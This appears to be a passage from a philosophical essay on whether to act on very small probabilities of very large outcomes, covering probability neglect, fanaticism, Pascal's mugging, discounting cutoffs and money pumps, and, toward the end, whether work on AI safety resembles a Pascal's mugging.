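Separate research on outrage supports the same conclusion. In a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people responded identically to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 from nuclear waste, but they distinguished between levels of risk from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Zeckhauser and Sunstein concede that people may want compensation for being wronged, whatever the odds. If so, those people were counting an additional harm rather than neglecting probability.

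The more general finding, that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, doesn't depend on emotion and is supported by more and larger experiments than the special role of fear. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each participant saw only one of the risks, and few people can judge what 1 in a million means without something to compare it with. But people still respond weakly when they see different risks side by side. In one such study, over 40% of respondents would pay no more for a much larger reduction in the risk of death than for a smaller one.

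Nearly all of these studies also asked people what they *would* pay, and answers may change when real money is involved. Sunstein expects markets to reduce the effect, since some buyers notice how risks differ, and prices adjust to them. He claims only that large differences in probability matter much less than they should when emotions are strong, not that people are usually indifferent to them.

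The results do explain why a stakes-only argument can persuade an audience. If a speaker describes the flood or the plague vividly enough, listeners may never ask how likely it is, and they may support the same precaution at 1% as at 99%. They may accept even a sound threshold argument because of the stakes alone, without considering whether the probability meets the threshold.

People who neglect probability can also worry too little. When experimenters told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. But someone who makes two trips a day for seventy years faces that risk about 51,000 times, for a total chance of a little over 1%. Buckling a belt takes almost no effort, so people should have worried more in this case.

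For the same reason, the experiments cannot show that any particular fear is unfounded. The researchers told people the probabilities and measured how their answers changed from one figure to another. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to find out the probability. Residents below the dam might be so afraid of a flood that they would demand the $2 million repair even if the chance of failure were one in a billion. That would be probability neglect, but they would still be right about the repair, because the engineers put the chance of failure at 1% or more, which is above the 0.4% threshold.

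## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should refuse the mugger, but it is harder to say what rule of reasoning he would break by paying. Under expected value theory, the option with the higher expected value is better. If there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, a large enough prize therefore makes up for any probability above zero, however small. This conclusion, called fanaticism, is that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a probability ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

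Fanaticism doesn't go as far as the stakes-only argument, because the required prize V can depend on its probability ε. A fanatic considering a particular prize therefore still has to ask how likely it is. But if fanaticism is true, nobody can dismiss an argument merely because it relies on a chance of one in a quadrillion. Likewise, a fanatic about suffering would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering for a sufficiently longer time.

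Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates the view with a donor who has $2,000 to give. One charity distributes bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to build computers from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could support infinitely many blissful lives. A donation to this research with only a 1 in 10^100 chance of making the difference would still have a higher expected value than the bednets, even if the bednets saved a billion people. Wilkinson's own intuition is against the research, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks every way of avoiding it is worse.

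### Fifty thousand trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

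| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But a person who accepts all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

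Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. On a *reckless* theory, every trade in the chain is worth making, and so is giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. (Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism.) On a *timid* theory, at least one of the trades is not worth making, so some tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large. On an *intransitive* theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

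People with intransitive preferences can be exploited. Suppose the dying person pays a penny for each trade, or $500 in all, and then pays another penny to exchange the last ticket for the original one. They now have the ticket they started with and $500.01 less. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the general form, in which someone's preferences lead them to spend money on a thing that would have been theirs without paying, although they could foresee every offer. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour intransitivity, but they concede that their paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously. Most of the dispute is between recklessness and timidity.

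### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson first tries to weaken the intuition that fanaticism is absurd by citing evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. This is a good reason to distrust a gut reaction to odds of one in a trillion. The intuition behind the devil's trades also needs care, because nobody can picture the difference between 10^30,000 and 10^30,001 years.

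Wilkinson's next argument concerns consistency. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and holds that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Wilkinson asks whether such a chance could ever be better than saving *one* life for certain.

Suppose a person prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some huge number of lives to saving one life, but reverses that preference when both numbers of lives are multiplied by 1,000. Their ranking depends on scale, since the odds and proportions are the same in both choices. That is hard to justify for anyone who thinks the thousandth life is worth as much as the first.

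If they say no for one life and for every smaller good, there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. A chance of saving 10 billion people would then be no better than a very slightly larger chance of sparing somebody a headache.

The arguments Wilkinson considers strongest are about facts that should be irrelevant. Suppose a safe option adds v to the value of the world, and a risky option adds V with probability ε. The world's total value also includes B, the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt. The chooser can't change B and doesn't know exactly what it is.

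Take any level of total value, u. The safe option reaches u if B is at least u − v. The risky option reaches u if B alone is at least u, or if the long shot succeeds (assuming that V is large enough to make up for whatever happened in Egypt). So the safe option does better only when B falls in the narrow band just below u and the long shot fails. The risky option does better only when B falls below that band and the long shot succeeds. The risky option is therefore at least as likely to reach u when

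(1 − ε) × P(u − v ≤ B < u) ≤ ε × P(B < u − v).

If the chooser is uncertain enough about B, B is unlikely to fall in any particular narrow band. For some probability distributions, the risky option is then at least as likely as the safe one to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some. Any option that meets these two conditions is better by stochastic dominance, a principle that is very hard to deny, so the risky option is better in these cases.

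Opponents of fanaticism therefore face an embarrassing result, because they refuse the long shot when they know what happened in ancient Egypt but have to accept it when they are sufficiently unsure. Wilkinson adds a version about the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists know less well. Before any digging, the chooser must say that the long shot is better than the safe option. But they could spend years excavating to find out B, and they already know that any possible discovery would lead them to say that the long shot is no better.

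How much this matters in practice depends on the chooser's uncertainty. Wilkinson uses the example of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually fat tails, and says its width parameter must be at least v/ε, which is a billion lives for a choice between one life and a one-in-a-billion chance. The lower tail must also extend without limit. Anyone who can set a limit on how bad ancient history was escapes the argument, because at levels just above that limit only the safe option can be ahead. Wilkinson grants that people may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem, but he cites Christian Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for the problem to arise in many choices with odds of one in a billion or better. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the premises of his own argument against objections from Russell and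 Goodsell.

### What fanaticism costs

Fanatics have consistency problems too. The oldest comes from the St Petersburg game, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who wins any amount should therefore want to give it back and play again. This conflicts with the seemingly obvious principle that if one gamble is better than every possible result of another, it is the better gamble. A second St Petersburg game is better than every possible result of the first, so the principle implies that the second game is better, even though the two are identical and therefore equally good.

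Reckless theories other than expected value theory face the same problem. Beckstead and Thomas build a similar game for any reckless theory by choosing each prize so that a small chance of winning it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. Anyone who accepts a reckless theory must give up either the principle about gambles and their results or an even more plausible one, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

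Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's wager. A reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some very long but finite life to a hundred years for certain. An infinite life would be better still, so they must also prefer the same chance of an infinite life to the hundred years. The same reasoning applies to any probability and any finite alternative. Someone who accepts fanaticism about finite prizes and thinks infinite ones are possible must therefore accept a true stakes-only argument.

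Beckstead and Thomas describe a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and is right. It can use its resources to create a utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its members are obsessed with infinity, they will keep looking, grow more and more certain of failure, and never build the utopia. Today the practical difference might be smaller, because protecting humanity's long-term survival seems a good way to pursue either aim. But the reasons for acting would be very strange. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking would be that a longer life gives science more time to discover how to make someone's life infinitely good, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be only a minor reason.

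Some people may hope to avoid all this by being unsure whether fanaticism is true. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this may not help. Suppose a person handles uncertainty about moral theories as they would any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility, and prefers an option whenever no theory they find credible ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, their overall utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

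u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight α is positive. If any one of these functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum. Even slight confidence in a reckless theory therefore makes the person reckless. One can take this as a reason to be reckless or as an objection to the method, and the second reading seems better, since the method lets a theory that the person almost certainly rejects determine their choices. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose that people should instead follow the moral theory they find most credible.

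### A limit on value

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value, or the utility that represents it in decisions, has an upper limit. Under expected value theory this is the only way, because recklessness is equivalent to value having no upper limit.

Suppose x years of happy life are worth

1,000x/(x + 1,000)

units. Ten years are worth about 9.9 units and a thousand years are worth 500, but no length of life is worth 1,000. Someone with these values would accept the devil's first six trades, which give a 99.4% chance of a million years. They would refuse the seventh. A million years are worth 999.001 units, and a 99.9% chance of *any* longer life is worth at most 999. The mugger can't exploit this person either, since nothing he promises is worth more than 1,000 units, and at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion that is worth about three millionths of a second of happy life.

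This is timidity, and it has drawbacks beyond refusing the seventh trade. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns the mechanism so that, if triggered, it saves 10,000 lives with 99% probability and 999 otherwise. This seems a great improvement. Suppose the engineer makes a thousand such changes in all, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. The final version has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may rank it no higher than the original, although every change looked like an improvement.

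A limit on value can also make people extremely cautious at ordinary odds. Suppose one coin toss gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, while a second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10 billion happy years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, and the first toss is better.

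If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, distant events matter too. Enough happiness in remote galaxies long ago would bring the world near its limit, so lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. A limit can even make some long shots more attractive. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the recorded history is true, the world is already about as good as it can be, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost no value. So a benefit to a few people that arrives only if the conspiracy theory is true might have the higher expected value.

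A limit on how *bad* things can be, which arguments about disasters would need, is even harder to believe in. The ten-billionth year of a happy life might add little, but another year of agony doesn't seem to matter any less because many came before it. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit for this reason.

Some decision theorists have limited utility partly to avoid infinite expected values, which are hard to compare. Doubling every prize in the St Petersburg game ought to make it better, but twice infinity is still infinity. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) solves this problem by using hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many different infinite ones. On his method, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, while 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. The St Petersburg game is then worth ω, the game with doubled prizes is worth 2ω, and a 50%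 chance of playing the original game is worth ω/2. Ord concludes that decision theorists were premature to change how they rank finite options to escape a technical problem.

Ord is right about that motive. But ω is larger than every finite number, so the game is still worth more than any prize it can pay. His arithmetic also doesn't change the expected value of a finite prize at tiny odds, so someone who wants a limit because they find fanaticism unbelievable still has that reason.

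### Treating small probabilities as zero

The other main response leaves value unlimited and changes how probabilities count. In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon later took a similar view. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton revives Bernoulli's idea and calls it "Nicolausian discounting". He argues that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility will almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no benefit.

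Monton's reason is that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough for luck to even out at the mugger's odds. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* calculates that someone who accepted a deal with a 1 in 10^21 chance of success every second for sixty years would make about 1.9 billion deals and have a 99.9999999998% chance of never seeing one succeed.

Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for their own benefit. He doubts that it works in morality, where countless people make decisions and one person's long shots may succeed even if another's don't. That reply requires an enormous number of people, because even if 10 billion people each made 1.9 billion such deals, the chance of at least one success would be about 2%.

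The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers another defense of ignoring small probabilities, which is that people have limited time and brainpower, so no rule should require perfect precision of them. Everyone accepts that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so a rule that allows a margin of error should also let them ignore outcomes with a probability close to zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below ε, then by the same reasoning they may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. In any case, the version Smith prefers doesn't rule out fanaticism, because in a gamble with finitely many outcomes it sets the cutoff below the probability of the least likely outcome.

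A cutoff also needs a rule for what counts as an outcome. Ten years of happy life could unfold in billions of slightly different ways, each very improbable. A person who treated each way as a separate outcome would ignore them all and see no value in a 50% chance of ten happy years. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by sorting outcomes from worst to best. On their version, called tail discounting, a person ignores the extreme results at either end when the probability of doing at least that badly, or at least that well, is below the cutoff. Those results are used only to break ties. The different versions of ten happy years count together because they are about equally good.

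### Where to put the cutoff, and what it does to choices

It is hard to decide where to put the cutoff. The essay on ignoring small probabilities proposes disregarding any chance that a person should expect to come true less than once in a lifetime, given how often they will face it. Its author admits that this cutoff is probably too high, because it implies that people should not wear seat belts. One could lower it to a thousandth of an expected occurrence per lifetime, but a commenter objects that this only avoids Pascal's mugging by definition, by choosing the level at which to stop worrying.

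With any cutoff, advice changes abruptly as a risk crosses it. The same commenter imagines someone who lives eighty years and faces a catastrophe of almost unlimited badness. This person ignores the catastrophe if it strikes every 80.01 years on average, but makes preventing it the purpose of their life if it strikes every 79.99 years. Another commenter considers phasing the risk in gradually, starting at one expected occurrence per hundred lifetimes. They find that this mostly moves the problem, because when the harm is large enough, the jump happens at about once in 8,000 years instead.

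A cutoff also permits long shots just above it. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, Beckstead and Thomas's illustrative figure, the dying person would accept 11,507 of the devil's trades. They would give up a guaranteed year of life for a chance barely above 1 in 100,000, then regard the next ticket as worthless. This is unlikely to satisfy anyone who adopted the cutoff to avoid reckless bets. Beckstead and Thomas mention that a vague cutoff might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. Vagueness makes the cutoff look less arbitrary, but a person offered the 11,508th trade still has to accept or refuse it.

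Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of discounting small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. Letting the cutoff vary with the context doesn't avoid this problem.

People who use cutoffs can also be exploited. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that discounting violates the Continuity axiom, which Pascal's wager also violates, and the Independence axiom. Independence requires that a given chance of a better prize be better than the same chance of a worse one, all else equal.

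Violating Independence can cost money. Suppose someone who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 faces a fair coin toss. If it lands tails, they get nothing. If it lands heads, they choose between $100 and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 60,000 chance of $10 million. After heads, the ticket's chance is above the cutoff and its expected value is about $167, so they will take the ticket. Before the toss, the chance of winning the lottery is only 1 in 120,000, which they treat as zero, while a coin toss for $100 is worth $50. They would therefore pay $10 in advance to have the ticket removed from the choice, even though they could keep the $10 and turn the ticket down after heads.

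The person could avoid the payment by deciding before the toss to take the $100 and sticking to that decision. But then, after heads, they must refuse a ticket that their own rule ranks higher. Kosonen considers several ways to escape exploitation and concludes that the money pump for Independence makes discounting less plausible. This is a serious problem for a rule that was attractive because it would stop people from being cheated out of their money, though Kosonen notes that much of her discussion also applies to other theories that violate Independence.

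### Dividing a risk into pieces

The most practical objection is that one can divide almost any risk into pieces small enough to ignore. Suppose that in a country of 70 million people, each person crosses one road a day and cars injure 2,000 pedestrians a year. The risk of injury is then about 1 in 13 million per crossing. If failing to look makes an injury a hundred times more likely, the risk rises to about 1 in 130,000, which is still below the cutoff of 1 in 100,000. Someone who applied the cutoff to each crossing would therefore never look.

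Over seventy years of daily crossings, the same person would have about an 18% chance of injury. If everyone followed the rule, the country would have around 200,000 injuries a year instead of 2,000. Looking both ways is plainly worth the trouble, but someone applying the cutoff would decide against it at every crossing.

Risks can be divided within a single decision too. A commenter on the same essay imagines an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each risk is negligible on its own, but if the risks are independent, the probability of getting at least one disease is about 63%. Nothing about the diet determines whether to count "disease" as one possibility or a million. Barrington (2022) argues more generally, in *Deontological decision theory*, that the results of ignoring improbable possibilities inevitably depend on how one divides the possibilities.

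Tail discounting handles the diet reasonably well, since it adds together all outcomes at least as bad as a given disease. It doesn't help with the road, because each crossing is a separate decision. A natural and sensible reply is to apply the cutoff to a whole policy, such as never looking, rather than to single acts. This distinguishes the road from the mugging, because the probabilities add up to 18% over a lifetime of careless crossings, but only to about 2 in a trillion if someone accepts a mugger's deal every second for sixty years.

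The reply still requires deciding how many risks to add together. A policy might cover one person's road crossings, everything dangerous that person does, or the conduct of a whole country. The essay on small probabilities leaves open whether the relevant lifetime is that of a person or of the human species. Even very remote risks rise above the cutoff if the grouping is wide enough, and the risks that ordinary precautions guard against fall below it if the grouping is narrow enough. Expected value theory avoids this problem because a risk of 8 in a million contributes the same amount to the total however one groups it.

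The commenter who gave the diet example also shows how someone could make money from people who consider each risk separately. In an "Inverse Lottery", 10,000 people take tickets. One of them, chosen at random, must pay $20,000, and each of the others receives $1. Anyone who ignores chances of 1 in 10,000 will see the ticket as a free dollar. The organiser collects $20,000 and pays out $9,999.

### Risks that no cutoff excuses

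All of these theories have serious drawbacks, and it would be rash to be certain of any of them. A cutoff is most defensible as a rule of thumb for claims like the mugger's, where the combined chance stays negligible across every such offer a person could ever receive. It is a poor general principle of rational choice because it gives different answers when the same risk is described in different ways.

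The dispute matters much less for ordinary risks. A 1% chance of disaster is a thousand times greater than the illustrative cutoff of 1 in 100,000. The rule about expected occurrences in a lifetime would ignore a 1% risk that a person faces only once, but its author rejects that version of the rule because of seat belts. Limits on value don't make a 1% chance negligible either. In the example above, a 1% chance of losing a thousand happy years counts as a loss of 5 units, about the same as losing five happy years for certain.

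People sometimes ignore chances of this size. Wilkinson cites a study in which some subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These subjects may have felt that 1% was too small to matter, but a hundred such operations would give a person about a 63% chance of permanent harm.

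A risk has to be counted over the whole period that a decision affects. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year, its chance of failing in any given hour is about 1 in 880,000, and an owner who ignores probabilities below some cutoff could dismiss the risk in every hour of the year. A repair protects the valley for the whole year, so the probability to compare with its cost is 1%.

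## High stakes with ordinary probabilities

Real arguments from high stakes seldom involve odds as small as the mugger's. But people often compare them to Pascal's wager because the stakes are large, even when the probability is 1% or 10%. Yudkowsky (2009) named this mistake in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*. A listener hears about a huge payoff, recognises "the Pascal's wager fallacy", and assumes without checking that the argument has the wager's other faults.

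### From a large payoff to a small probability

Yudkowsky's main example is cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. An advocate says that if cryonics works, it could give someone at least a thousand more years of life. A listener asks whether that isn't a form of Pascal's wager. *The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy* sets out the reasoning behind this response roughly as follows:

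1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
2. Therefore, the argument for it works even if the probability is tiny.
3. Therefore, the probability is tiny.
4. Therefore, it isn't worth thinking about.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. The $100 bolt for the dam would be worth fitting even if the chance of failure were only 1 in 4 million, but the owner can't infer the actual chance from that. The engineers put it at 1% or more.

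Yudkowsky argues that Pascal's wager fails because of its tiny probability and the rival gods, and that cryonics has neither problem. Current neuroscience would lead one to expect revival if brains store memories the way scientists think, the cryonics organisations survive, and technology keeps advancing. He considers the bad possibilities, such as waking up in a dystopia that doesn't let people die, too exotic to cancel out the good ones.

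Many people would dispute the case for cryonics because they read the evidence differently. Suppose someone values the money that cryonics costs as much as one year of life. If revival would give them a thousand more years, the threshold probability is 1 in 1,000. A person who estimates a 5% chance of revival should sign up. A biologist who thinks that memories depend partly on the states of proteins inside neurons, and that freezing disrupts those states, might estimate 1 in 10,000 and decline. Both treat the case for cryonics as a threshold argument, since each compares an estimated chance of revival with the threshold.

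Yudkowsky's other example is less convincing. Under the known laws of physics, nobody can live forever, because a finite amount of matter can do only a finite amount of computation, and the universe is expanding too fast for anyone to collect infinite matter. But those laws might be wrong, and many simple alternatives would allow endless computation. Yudkowsky concludes that humanity could have an infinite future, and that losing it would outweigh every finite mistake. Someone asked him whether this was a form of Pascal's wager, and the question was fair. He is right that this possibility has some support apart from its payoff, but because the payoff is infinite, that support makes no difference to the advice.

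Listeners are sometimes right to be suspicious. An advocate who mentions a thousand years of life without giving a probability has described only the stakes, and people who want money for a hopeless cause often promise enormous benefits. The listener should then ask how likely the benefit is.

The probability given in answer might sound ordinary but be much too high. *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, an online exchange about the same mistake, includes the point that any finite version of the wager needs a high enough probability. A bad argument with finite stakes may therefore depend on giving something absurd a 1 in 2,000 chance. A sceptic who objects to that number is disputing the argument's premise about the evidence.

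### Whether the point is out of date

In *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a 2013 discussion of the post, one reader objects that the post came before the discussions of Pascal's mugging and is now "fairly wrong". The reader argues that the large payoff really is the problem with the wager. In this view, rival gods don't cancel out exactly, since a religion's existence is slight evidence for it, and someone can always invent a god with a better heaven. Another reader replies that this confuses the wager with the mugging, and that the wager fails because it leaves out Islam and every other competing religion.

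The objection is partly mistaken about the history. Yudkowsky published his version of the mugging in 2007, and the 2009 post acknowledges that payoffs growing faster than their probabilities shrink are a serious problem. Much of the debate, including Bostrom's dialogue, did come later.

But the mugging depends on the mugger being able to raise the payoff at will, and no one can do that with a dam or a thousand years of life. The reader who called the post out of date also accepts its central point, that people shouldn't dismiss an argument merely because it combines a large payoff with a low but not tiny probability.

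People still mistake arguments with high stakes and ordinary probabilities for Pascal's muggings. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* describes how readers responded to an argument about insects. There are about 10^18 insects, so even a 10% chance that they feel intense pain would mean that they account for nearly all the expected intense pain in the world. Many readers called this a Pascal's mugging. One could reasonably object that 10% is too high, or that an insect's pain would be very faint. But the number of insects comes from observation, unlike the mugger's quadrillions of happy days, and few people would dismiss a 10% risk of death in Russian roulette as too small to worry about.

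The essay also suggests that people call an argument a Pascal's wager mainly when its conclusion would require them to change their lives. Its author has never heard anyone apply the label to worries that the war in Ukraine might become nuclear. This is one person's impression, but it is a useful warning to anyone who finds the label convenient.

An older example comes from 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to persuade Enrico Fermi that splitting uranium atoms might start a chain reaction, which would make nuclear weapons possible. By Szilard's account, Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that the possibility was remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In 1942, Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

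Rabi was right that a 10% chance was too high to dismiss, but his reply would have been less effective if Fermi had said 1 in 10,000. Someone who wants to end the conversation can always choose a smaller number. A very low probability needs evidence too. Nobody had yet seen a chain reaction, but this was weak evidence against one, because nobody would have seen one in 1939 even if it was possible.

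### One in a million

There is no precise point at which a probability becomes too small to take seriously, but one in a million is a cautious upper limit for calling a probability "Pascalian". People routinely guard against risks of about that size, and most would call this prudent.

Aviation is a clear example. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The chance of a fatal crash caused by engine failure is less than one in a million per flight. Airlines still use aircraft that can land safely after losing an engine, and pilots practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the planning once would almost certainly land safely, but few passengers would find that acceptable.

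Buildings are similar. Perhaps one in a million collapses each year, and the rate is that low because designers, builders and inspectors all work to prevent collapses. A single careless inspection will probably do no harm, because good engineers make sure that one mistake isn't enough to cause a disaster. For the same reason, each careful inspection reduces the risk only slightly.

Voting involves even smaller probabilities. The chance that one vote decides an election is roughly k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. With 10 million voters, that is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. If the better party's victory would be worth $10 billion to the country, a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it is worth $1,000 to the country in expectation, although the voter's own share may be less than a cent. If chances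 below one in a million didn't count, someone who votes for the country's benefit would lose this reason to vote.

The probability that an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole planet hits the Earth is about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. The probability for the coming century is even lower, because astronomers have looked for such asteroids and found none on a collision course. They continue to search, engineers have tested ways to deflect an asteroid, and most people seem glad of this work.

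These examples show what people do, which may not be what they should do. Perhaps airlines spend too much on safety, or the money for asteroid searches would do more good elsewhere. But anyone who argues this has to compare the cost with the expected benefit, so they can't also say the probability is too small to count.

The aviation example is also less extreme than it looks. A one-in-a-million risk per flight comes to about ten crashes over 10 million flights, so an aviation regulator isn't managing a remote risk. The asteroid is the better test because its tiny probability already covers the whole planet for a century.

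The benchmark also does not mean that every one-in-a-million risk justifies a precaution. A chance that small would be far below the 0.4% threshold for the dam repair.

It can be reasonable to act on even smaller probabilities if good evidence supports them. If an election had a hundred times as many voters and affected a hundred times as many people, each vote would be a hundred times less likely to be decisive, but the result would matter a hundred times more. The case for voting would be just as strong. Astronomers might also have models good enough to show that a new tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. That figure would deserve more trust than the one in a quadrillion that Pascal made up for the man in the pub.

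This is good practical advice because it identifies what is wrong with most muggings, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about fanaticism. The devil's tickets have exact, undisputed probabilities, and hardly anyone would want to end up with the last one. Some people would also rather account for weak evidence by lowering the estimate, and then treat the lower figure like any other probability.

### The probability of making a difference

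A disaster can be likely even when a particular person has almost no chance of preventing it. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he reminds you how many people's fates depend on the coin. When you say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

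Suppose you give the stranger a one in a quadrillion chance of being able to fix the coin toss, which determines whether 10 quadrillion people go to hell. The probability of the disaster is ½, but your payment removes only a quadrillionth of that risk, so it has a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of making a difference. The expected benefit is five people saved from hell. This calculation depends on the stranger's claim just as much as Bostrom's mugging does, and the high chance of hell doesn't make the claim any more believable. The example also works without God, since the stranger could claim to be able to deflect an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

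Thornley argues that both sides of a common exchange about AI are wrong. One person says that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, and another replies that it can't be, because "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high. The second person cites the chance of a catastrophe when the relevant chance is that of averting one. The first person is wrong too, Thornley says, because someone who works on AI safety has a reasonable chance of making a difference. His reasons are that the future of AI is still open and that most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

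Thornley is right about the reply, but the argument from acquaintances is weak, because although billions of people are a few introductions away from a president, very few will ever change a president's mind. Influence can also do harm. People who work on AI safety suspect some of each other's projects of increasing the risk, so a person deciding whether to join them should consider the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of preventing one.

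The stakes themselves can be improbable. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the fair point that a 10% or even a 1% chance of human extinction is an ordinary probability. A commenter replies that critics usually have in mind the probability that the future will contain septillions of people. Humanity might survive this century but never become that numerous, and a high risk of near-term extinction makes such a future less likely. Counting only the people alive today avoids this difficulty.

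### Small contributions to a large total

Suppose a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, and 100,000 people work to prevent it. Together they lower its probability from 10% to 9%, which saves 80 million lives in expectation. On average, each of them lowers the probability by one in 10 million and saves 800 lives in expectation.

One in 10 million is below the benchmark of one in a million, so any one of these people might worry about being mugged. But if they all quit for that reason, the risk would go back up to 10%. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* makes the same point about AI risk: it can't be right for everyone to ignore an important problem because each person is unlikely to solve it. A closely related problem arises when people divide a risk into pieces small enough to ignore, except that here they divide the effort to prevent it.

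The mugger's offer is different because more participants don't make it more likely to work. Even if a hundred thousand people gave him their wallets, that wouldn't affect whether he can control God's coin. The table assumes that everyone in the shared effort contributes equally and that there is a one in a quadrillion chance the mugger is telling the truth.

| People taking part | Reduction in risk from the shared effort | Chance that the stranger can fix the coin |
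|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a quadrillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a quadrillion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a quadrillion |

Paying many different muggers would help a little if their claims were independent. But even if all 8 billion people on Earth each paid a different mugger, the chance that any of them was truthful would be about 8 in a million. In practice it would be worse, because the payments would attract more muggers. *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* imagines a world that pays everyone who claims to be an alien in need. Con artists end up with nearly all of its resources, leaving none for a real alien. The sensible answer to the mugger, according to the essay, is to offer help in principle and ask for evidence.

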